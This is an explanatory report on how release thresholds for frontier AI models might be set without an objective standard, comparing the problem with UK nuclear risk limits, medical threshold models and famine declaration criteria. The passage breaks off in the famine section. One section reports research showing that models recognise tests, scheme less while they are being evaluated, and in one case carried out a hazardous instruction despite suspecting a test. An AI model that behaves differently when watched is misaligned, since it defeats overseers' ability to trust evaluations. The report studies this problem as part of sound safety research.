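# Release thresholds for frontier AI models when no objective safety standard exists

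## What a release threshold is and why frontier models lack an agreed one

A release threshold is the condition that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must meet before its developer offers it to a given group of users. Thresholds matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs, and the same abilities can help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test a model before release and add safeguards to lower the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering and monitoring its use, and limiting who has access. Somebody must then judge whether the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is small enough.

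No agreed test or number settles whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The developer has a finished model and incomplete test results, and can release the model to everyone, release it to a small group or with some functions switched off, or wait. Releasing it may cause irreversible harm, while restricting or delaying it withholds benefits. Nuclear regulators, famine monitors, doctors in epidemics and vaccine authorities have also had to act before a scientific standard existed, and they used provisional thresholds.

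### The parts of a threshold

The phrase "safe enough" covers three judgements: how much risk to accept, how strong the evidence must be, and who decides. People can agree on one of these and still disagree about whether to release a model.

Risk in this sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and some industries set a numerical limit on how much they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators also have numerical limits.

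A limit is of little use until someone also decides how sure they must be that the product meets it. Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% chance of serious harm. Its testers' best estimate for a new model is 0.05%, but their data do not rule out 0.3%. The model passes if only the best estimate must be below the limit, but fails if the whole plausible range must be.

AI companies had largely defined the release thresholds for their own products by 2025, when Berkeley researchers Newman, Raman and colleagues objected in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. They pointed out that under food and drug regulation, manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety, because a party with an interest in the sale needs outside scrutiny. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check compliance. This goes further than independent testing,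 because if an outside tester measures a model against the company's own limit, the company still decides how much risk everyone else bears.

### Why no objective standard exists

Aviation regulators can estimate crash rates from a long record of past crashes, but frontier models have no such record for the worst harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms from AI as contested and largely unmeasured. The history of earlier models helps only a little, because a new frontier model usually matters for the things it can do that its predecessors could not.

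Developers therefore use tests as proxies for harm. Most company policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this treats capability as a proxy for risk and tends to leave out the circumstances in which harm would occur, such as the number and skill of the people who might attempt it. For example, a model may answer difficult virology questions, but how much likelier it makes an epidemic also depends on laboratories, materials and intentions, which the test does not measure.

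According to Kaur, test results support conclusions about real use only if there are enough tests to distinguish a real difference from chance, the test inputs resemble what users will send, and a pass reflects a general property of the model rather than success on those particular prompts. Kaur compares the problem to surrogate endpoints in medicine, where researchers measure something convenient, such as a blood value, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. The substitute is informative only if it predicts that outcome in the people who will take the drug.

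Disagreement about benefits also makes it harder to agree on a threshold. Some companies weigh benefits against risks in their frameworks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to cases with high uncertainty, effects on public goods and harms that are hard to measure. The benefits of a general-purpose model are spread over uses that nobody has listed in advance, so people can accept the same test results and still value a release differently. Someone who expects the model to speed up medical research will value its release far more than someone who expects slightly faster office work. Revenue clearly benefits the developer, but it is much less clear that it benefits a person who bears the risk and never uses the model.

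### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

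The identity of the model that produced a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, a bias that Li and colleagues partly corrected. They also measured only what models can do when asked, not whether a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic study of models' internal representations. The study found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations.

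The evidence on whether reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour and inserting reasoning about a test reduced it, which points to a causal effect. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes AI control of robots, offers weaker evidence in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a suspected test and in 39% of the rest. But a blatant hazard could prompt both the suspicion and the caution, so the suspicion may not explain the difference. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence on outcomes, and quotes a model whose reasoning mentioned that the situation might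 be a simulated test and that refusal might be the correct answer, but which carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight reasoning models, where adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

So the effect seems to differ between models and tasks, which leaves developers without a standard correction. A correction could be large enough to reverse a decision. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the limit of 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Averaging over more test runs would not reveal the gap, because they don't measure behaviour outside tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in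 Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document on at least one case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Ways of choosing an acceptable risk

People were looking for an objective measure of acceptable risk long before frontier models existed. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the available methods, and Fischhoff and his co-authors published a book on the subject, *Acceptable risk*, in 1981. They sorted the methods into three groups. Professional judgement leaves the solution to technical experts. Comparison with precedent, which they called bootstrapping, uses the risks society has already accepted as a guide to new ones. Formal analysis models the problem and calculates the best decision.

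They found that none of these methods is always reliable. Deciding what risk is acceptable means choosing between alternatives, so the answer depends on which alternatives are available and what the chooser values. No single number can therefore express acceptable risk for a whole society. They wrote that the search for an "objective method" is "doomed to failure" and can hide the value judgements that people make along the way. They regarded even the choice of method as political, because each method favours certain interests.

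All of these approaches appear in decisions about AI. A developer relies on professional judgement when its own specialists read the test results and declare a model ready. These specialists know the model best, but Fischhoff and colleagues warned that even the most knowledgeable experts may understand a new hazard incompletely, and that outsiders sometimes have information the experts lack.

AI developers compare a release with precedent by assessing its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This kind of comparison needs a stable baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use several: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's current one. If the baseline moves with each release, small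 increases compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% over the last leave it about 2.6 times as high as at the start, though each increase could pass as modest.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, described how people choose when they cannot calculate the best option. They set a level of aspiration, examine options as they come up, and take the first one that is good enough to reach that level. Simon called this satisficing. A release threshold works in much the same way. The developer improves the safeguards until some version passes, then releases that version rather than searching for the safest model it could ever build.

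A developer that satisfices avoids an impossible calculation but still has to decide where to set the threshold. Simon also expected people to lower their aspirations when they find nothing acceptable. If a developer's model keeps failing while a competitor prepares a launch, lowering the threshold will often be the easiest way to pass. Such a change is easier to notice if someone wrote down a reason for the original level beforehand, and formal analysis can provide one.

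### The break-even probability

The calculation comes from medicine. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

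A release decision has the same structure, except that the usual question concerns the chance that things go wrong. Let p be the probability that the release turns out harmful. A safe release gains B and a harmful one loses H, both measured against not releasing. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p) × B − p × H

and this is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

The limit on p is the highest acceptable chance that acting will hurt. It equals one minus Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, which is the lowest acceptable chance that acting will help.

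If a safe release does 1 unit of good and a harmful one does 999 units of harm, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If the harmful release does 9,999 units of harm, the limit falls to 0.01%. A tenfold disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be therefore affects the decision as much as a tenfold change in its measured probability. Two careful people can agree on every test result and still reach opposite decisions about whether to release the model.

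When severe outcomes are possible, a single decision maker's uncertainty about H is a reason for a lower threshold. Suppose they think losses of 999 and 9,999 are equally likely. The expected loss is then 5,499, and the limit is about 0.018%. This is much closer to the strict limit than to the lax one because the larger loss accounts for most of the average.

B has an equal and opposite effect on the sum, so disagreement about benefits also changes the result. The sum also depends on which alternative the release is compared with. If other available models already allow a certain harm, H should include only the harm that the release adds, and B only the benefit it adds.

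The formula is a considerable simplification. It includes only two outcomes, while a real release has many, and it treats equal expected losses alike, whoever bears them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues address part of this by adding a weight for how a particular patient values the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. A patient can supply that weight, but the people exposed to a frontier model have no single representative who could, so the question of who decides remains open.

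There is some evidence that people reason in roughly this way. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases about blood clots in the lung and about leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower, as the threshold model predicts. A version of the model that included intuition and regret matched their choices better than expected value alone. The survey was small and used hypothetical patients, but it suggests that gut feeling will still influence decisions when there is a formal threshold, even among people who have just read what the calculation recommends.

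### What a clean test record can establish

Once there is a limit, the developer needs evidence that the model falls below it, usually a series of tests in which nothing bad happened. Surgeons faced the same question when keyhole operations spread and some reported no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

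If n trials are independent and each has probability p of causing harm, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful event more than 95% of the time.

| Loss from a harmful release, with B = 1 | Break-even limit | Clean independent trials needed |
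|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 299 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing a model on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

These figures are valid only if the trials resemble real use and one result does not predict the next. Published AI results rarely meet these conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report zero or near-zero outcomes. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula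 for independent trials, and a reported 0% with no denominator cannot be used in one at all.

A finding of no harm also depends on how well the test detects harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked when they report "no events". In AI testing, an automated grader that misses harmful answers will give an unsafe model a clean record.

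The rule of three bounds the rate per trial, but the break-even limit applies to the whole release. If a trial is a single request, a rate of 0.1% still permits 1,000 harmful answers per million requests. 3,000 clean trials would support a 0.1% limit on a release only if each trial represented the full course of a release, including the most determined users, and nobody can run that many trials of that kind.

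Kaur calculates how much a clean test result should change a person's mind. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model produces harm in 0.1% of trials, and the other is that safeguards have halved this to 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so someone who began at even odds would still give the first a probability of about 44%. A clean run is much stronger evidence when harms are common. If the rival rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of the same size favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one failure favours the lower rate, since the higher rate would produce about five on average. When harms are rare, a single failure counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean run.

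Larger benchmarks stop being practical for very rare harms. Kaur considers a budget of 100,000 trials and asks only that a clean result halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, that budget is too small to achieve even that. Making tests more discriminating helps more than making them longer. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. Those success rates are illustrative. To know them for a real attack, testers would need models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

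The upper bound from the rule of three is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, not the rate that the tester should expect. A developer who puts it into the break-even formula as a cautious estimate may hold back a model that the rest of the evidence supports releasing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound this way can backfire in decision calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty.

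### When waiting is worth its cost

Delaying a release makes a model no safer by itself, but it has value when it produces information that could change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), applies this idea to medical tests by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

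For a release the order is reversed. The developer should release at once when harm is improbable enough, withhold when harm is so probable that no available test result could justify release, and test further in between. In the earlier case with B = 1 and H = 999, where the limit is 0.1%, suppose the developer puts the probability of harm at 0.2%. On present evidence it should not release. Suppose also that a new test would catch 90% of harmful models and pass every safe one. If the model passes, the probability of harm drops to about 0.02% and release becomes worthwhile. Averaged over both results, the option to test first is worth about 0.8 of B, so the developer should wait if the loss from delay is smaller than that.

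If the test caught only 10% of harmful models, a pass would lower the probability of harm from 0.2% to 0.18%, which is still above the limit. The developer would withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would have no value for this decision, even if it took just as many weeks to run. If the developer already puts the probability of harm at 0.001%, even the good test adds less than 1% of B, because it would so seldom reverse the decision, and a short delay could easily outweigh that gain.

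The choice of test therefore matters more than the length of the delay. If a model can distinguish the existing tests from ordinary work, another month of them may add thousands of clean trials but very little information. A better use of the month would be to build tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Another would be to begin a staged release, giving a small group access first and widening it as evidence accumulates. Staged release risks some harm that withholding the model would avoid, but it lets the developer observe real use and limits the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. It helps only with harms that appear at small scale and that the developer can still stop.

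## Nuclear power: choosing a number for tolerable risk

In the 1980s, nuclear regulators had to decide how safe a power station must be, although very few reactors had had a serious accident. Britain's regulator published numerical limits on the yearly risk of death and explained how it had chosen them. Some researchers now want similar limits for frontier AI.

### How Britain came to publish limits

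The limits grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. He thought that these judgements should rest on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. Many experts disagreed. Some considered the figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and others thought publishing them would only provoke objections.

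As a result, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry, this one into a station at Hinkley Point. The document distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

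HSE wrote that the final judgement was not for experts alone to make, because other people had to bear the risk. Few of those people took part at first. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament's proceedings, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments by July 1988. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework beyond nuclear power, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

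### Where the numbers came from

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure means | Comparison or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should bear | High-risk groups in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Proposed at the Hinkley Point inquiry |
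| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Risk of electrocution at home |

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that British workers already ran. The highest risk of death that any large group ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, exceeded it. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, because workers know about the risk and have some choice about running it, while people who live near a plant do not have that choice and some are unusually vulnerable. The factor of ten was a judgement, and HSE remarked that the result happened to match the risk of dying in traffic.

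Fischhoff and colleagues called this kind of comparison with precedent "bootstrapping". It assumes that people who run a risk have in some sense agreed to it, but a miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. HSE itself cautioned that the same 1 in 1,000 chance of death from two different hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone.

Michael Barnes QC, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed the figure of 1 in 100,000. HSE declined to impose it on every industrial plant but adopted it for new nuclear stations. It did so partly because designers could achieve it, so the figure reflects what was feasible as well as what the public would tolerate.

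Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE thought this useful for managers but unsuitable as a standard, because the average depends on who counts as a worker. An operator could lower it by including staff who never go near the reactor. A rate of harm per conversation with an AI model has the same defect, since a developer can lower it by adding harmless conversations.

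### The duty between the limits

If a plant's risk is between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators call this keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

Suppose a backup pump would cost £2 million and prevent harm valued at £1 million. An operator using an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would not buy it. Under ALARP, an operator whose plant is just inside the upper limit would probably have to, because twice the benefit is hardly a grossly disproportionate cost. HSE expected operators to spend proportionately less as the risk fell, and perhaps nothing near the bottom of the range. Designers have since aimed for the bottom of the range. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* reports that the designers of the UK EPR reactor adopted objectives that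 correspond to the broadly acceptable level.

The operator also had to persuade HSE's nuclear inspectors that the plant was safe enough. It set out its reasoning in a structured argument called a safety case, and could not start construction until the inspectors were satisfied with the design. The inspectors could see all of the operator's analyses and could withhold consent at later stages. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the remaining risk.

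The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals in the same decade, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses them as a precedent. One goal covers the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant, and another covers the risk to the population within 50 miles. Unlike HSE, the Commission compared the risk of nuclear power with that of coal, which people would face if they did without the reactor but still wanted the electricity. American regulators use the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

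### Calculating an accident before it happens

The first reactor designers had no way to calculate the risk of an accident, so they relied on sturdy components and several layers of protection. Engineers later developed probabilistic safety analysis, in which they list the events that could start an accident, use diagrams called fault trees and event trees to map what might follow, and estimate from records of similar equipment how often each step would go wrong.

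In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it has to act. The chance of both failing together is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. HSE regarded this as remote enough to need no further precaution, unless something that affected the pumps could also affect the shutdown system.

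A shared cause can make a combined failure much more likely. If 1 in 1,000 of the pump failures came from an electrical fault that also disabled the shutdown system, the chance of both failing would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Inspectors might therefore demand one emergency pump driven by electricity and another by steam, because two identical pumps could fail together.

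For modern designs, the inspectors aimed to keep large releases of radioactivity to no more than one in 10 million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. HSE warned readers not to take such small figures literally. In 1988 it put the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then widened this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for things it could not quantify. By 1992 it judged that human factors would raise the probability of large releases less than tenfold, and that very unlikely natural events would add very little.

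Those allowances were judgements too, and accidents give some reason to doubt them. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the signals and suspended the emergency cooling of the core. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. HSE discussed both cases and thought British designs much harder to defeat in this way. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, knocked out most of the backup power for its cooling systems, and led to meltdowns in three reactors. HSE had given a massive inrush of the sea and a large meteorite as examples of events that a plant could not reasonably be required to prove it would survive. For such events, HSE relied instead on extra strength in the major components.

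If 500 reactors each met the target of one large release in 10 million years, the world would expect one about every 20,000 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart. That gap doesn't refute HSE's calculations, because neither plant was a modern British design. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE could not estimate the risks of Britain's own older stations. But operating experience cannot confirm that reactors meet the target either, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million reactor-years without a large release, or 60,000 years of running 500 reactors.

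Critics object that such risk models omit failures nobody foresaw, and the accidents support this objection. A calculated total covers only the sequences the analysts thought of, plus any allowance they added. The models are more dependable for comparing two designs or finding the weakest part of one, since many of the omissions affect both sides of the comparison.

HSE was stricter about software. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a complex program, and testing a representative sample can demonstrate only modest reliability. HSE therefore held that nobody could justify claiming that safety-critical reactor software fails less than about once in 10,000 demands. Writing several versions of a program helped less than one might expect, because experiments had found that separate designers sometimes made similar mistakes.

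### Proposals to set limits for AI

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that AI companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies mostly based their capability thresholds on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, rather than on how likely that harm was.

The proposal uses a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first chooses the risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills a given number of people. Analysts then build a risk model that traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, which the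 company can test for without recalculating the probability of an attack each time.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A risk threshold directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may track an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company does not spend heavily on biological risks while tolerating a much larger risk from cyberattacks. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder to ignore an inconvenient estimate or to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets developers choose how to reduce the risk, so it doesn't lock in safeguards that soon become outdated.

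The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The record of past harm is short, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. Critics also point out that a general-purpose technology has more uses than developers can foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues accept this but think regulators can specify which harms count, as courts do when they decide how far a person's responsibility extends.

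A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which partly undoes the advantage of choosing it in advance. The dispute shifts from how much risk is acceptable to how much risk a model poses, and the company still holds most of the evidence. One remedy would be to have different assessors judge how far a model helps with planning a biological weapon, acquiring the materials, producing it and releasing it, so that no single assessor could easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates themselves, as Britain's nuclear inspectors did.

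The last objection is that people disagree about values, such as how to weigh future generations or how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. This is a good reason to discuss the limit openly, but it doesn't supply a number. Other industries offer little agreement to copy. Many regulators use 1 in a million a year as the acceptable risk of an individual dying, apparently in part because they borrowed it from one another. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

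The scope of a limit matters almost as much as its level. If a limit counts only harm within 12 months of release, it excludes harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If each type of attack has its own limit, a model can meet every limit and still have a high total risk. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

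Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform but not determine capability thresholds, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set the limits.

### Whether an uncertain estimate is worth publishing

Companies still mostly used capability thresholds in April 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field. The newer numerical proposals they describe are mostly about how to estimate risk, rather than how much to accept. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted methods from aerospace and nuclear safety. Murray and colleagues proposed choosing representative scenarios, dividing each into steps, estimating what would happen without AI, and using test results to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models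 of cybersecurity risk.

This resembles the nuclear method, but with much weaker data. A pump has a record of failures, while a score on a hacking test is an indirect guide to how often a real criminal would succeed. Cyberattacks are a favourable case because they happen often, whereas Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant history at all. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem too precise. Companies often leave out a safety margin for testing errors, and usually do not explain how they would add up risks from different sources.

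Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies should publish numbers anyway. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities.

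Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and implicitly treat everything else as small. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated percentage, but they did not accept poor understanding as a reason to leave it out, because uncertainty should widen an estimate rather than remove it. They want companies to put a number on the total risk, including unforeseen causes, even if that number is a guess.

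They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, so they expect anyone who estimates the risk honestly to conclude that companies should stop. The complaint does not depend on that forecast, because someone who thinks the risk is very low could still ask a company to show its reasoning.

Koessler and colleagues worry more that unreliable numbers will make a decision look better founded than it is. Britain's experience partly supports publishing them. HSE's figures were uncertain but specific enough for Barnes to challenge, which led to a benchmark for new stations ten times stricter than the general limit. But he made that challenge at a public inquiry, and inspectors with full access to the operator's analyses could check the estimates behind a licence. Outsiders can do much less with an AI company's number if they cannot examine how the company reached it.

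### What a comparable limit would require

In 1988 HSE judged that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. In its comparisons it used an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. An epidemic that kills 50,000 is 500 times worse than an accident that kills 100. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for the epidemic is therefore 1 in 5 million a year, or 1 in 500,000 if the accident kills 1,000.

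Even the lower of these probabilities may be too lenient. HSE noted that society is especially averse to accidents that kill many people at once, and proportional scaling doesn't account for this. The original limit also covered many reactors together. If a limit of 1 in 5 million applied to 20 frontier models together and were divided equally, the limit for each model would be 1 in 100 million.

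No test could show directly that a model meets the 1 in 5 million limit. The limit applies to a year of use by everyone, so by the rule of three, the proof would require 15 million such years without an epidemic. The alternative is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply them, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose that once a decade some group seriously tries to cause such an epidemic with a model's help, and that without safeguards, 1 in 100 of these groups would succeed because of that help. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year. To reduce it to 1 in 5 million, the safeguards must stop all but 1 in 5,000 of the groups.

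Showing a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 by testing would take about 15,000 independent trials without a failure, each simulating a determined group that can rephrase its requests for months. The trials would also have to stay representative after release, when one person may find a way past the safeguards and publish it. A rate of 1 in 5,000 is already close to the lowest that HSE would accept as a claim for reactor software, which does one narrow job and which its designers keep as simple as they can.

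The other two numbers in the calculation are invented, and no test of the model could measure them. If a group tried every year instead of every decade, the safeguards could let through only 1 in 50,000 attempts. Suppose careful analysts could say only that the yearly risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. The limit of 1 in 5 million falls inside that range, so they could not use the comparison to decide whether to release the model.

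HSE addressed the software problem by insisting on a simpler, hard-wired system that could shut a reactor down if the computer protecting it failed, rather than by relying on more testing. A developer could similarly claim only modest reliability for a model's refusals and add a different kind of barrier, such as restricting who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

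## Famine: declaring an emergency on incomplete data

Famine monitors have to reach a judgement while people are already dying, often where nobody can carry out a proper survey, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator could spend years choosing a limit before a new station opened. Experts use famine thresholds to decide when to call a crisis an emergency or a famine, not to set a tolerable level of hunger, and they hope that governments and donors will respond.

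### The emergency threshold

Relief workers measure the severity of a crisis by its crude mortality rate, the number of deaths from all causes per 10,000 people per day. Traditionally, a rate of 1 signals an emergency. *Reference values for Health Needs Assessments* (2022), a reference sheet from the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC), assumes a normal rate of 0.5, so the emergency threshold is twice the normal rate. For children under five, the normal rate and the threshold are both twice as high.

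The assumed baseline fits some regions badly. CARE (2017), an aid organisation, lists a normal rate of 0.44 for sub-Saharan Africa but only 0.16 for the Middle East and North Africa. Deaths would have to rise a little more than twofold to reach 1 in sub-Saharan Africa, and more than sixfold in the Middle East and North Africa. The Sphere standards, which aid organisations wrote as a common minimum for disaster relief, therefore use a doubling of the local baseline where it is known and 1 per 10,000 where it isn't. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, also treats a doubling as the sign of an emergency. But under this relative rule, the more people ordinarily die in a place, the more must die before it qualifies as an emergency.

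A death rate is also a poor measure of a disaster's size. UNHCR points out that the death toll depends on how far the rate exceeds the baseline, for how long, and among how many people. An excess of 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day causes 36,500 deaths in a year among 2 million people, while a higher excess of 1.5 causes 225 deaths in a month in a camp of 50,000.

### The criteria for famine

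The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and aid organisations, sorts areas into five phases of hunger, of which famine is the worst. FEWS NET (2024), an American famine early-warning network, sets out the criteria:

- at least 20% of the population faces an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people per 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

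Phase 4, called "emergency", covers malnutrition rates of 15% to 30% and death rates of 1 to 2 per 10,000 people a day, according to USAID (2022). An area can therefore be well past the traditional emergency threshold and still not be in famine.

The IPC also grades the evidence. IPC (2025) reserves "famine with solid evidence" for areas with clear and compelling evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. "Famine with reasonable evidence" requires direct evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds (FEWS NET, 2025), and analysts infer the third from other information. The third is usually the death rate, which is the hardest to measure in a war. This category requires less certainty than the first, but the same severity.

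Before a famine is declared, a Famine Review Committee of outside specialists must examine the work of the analysts who collected the data. The August 2025 finding in Gaza was only the fifth famine classification since the IPC began in 2004, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*.

### What happens during a survey

Suppose the death rate in a district of 500,000 people has reached 2 per 10,000 a day. About 100 people die every day, so 3,000 die during a 30-day survey. At a baseline rate of 0.5 per 10,000 a day, 750 of them would have died anyway, so 2,250 of the deaths are excess.

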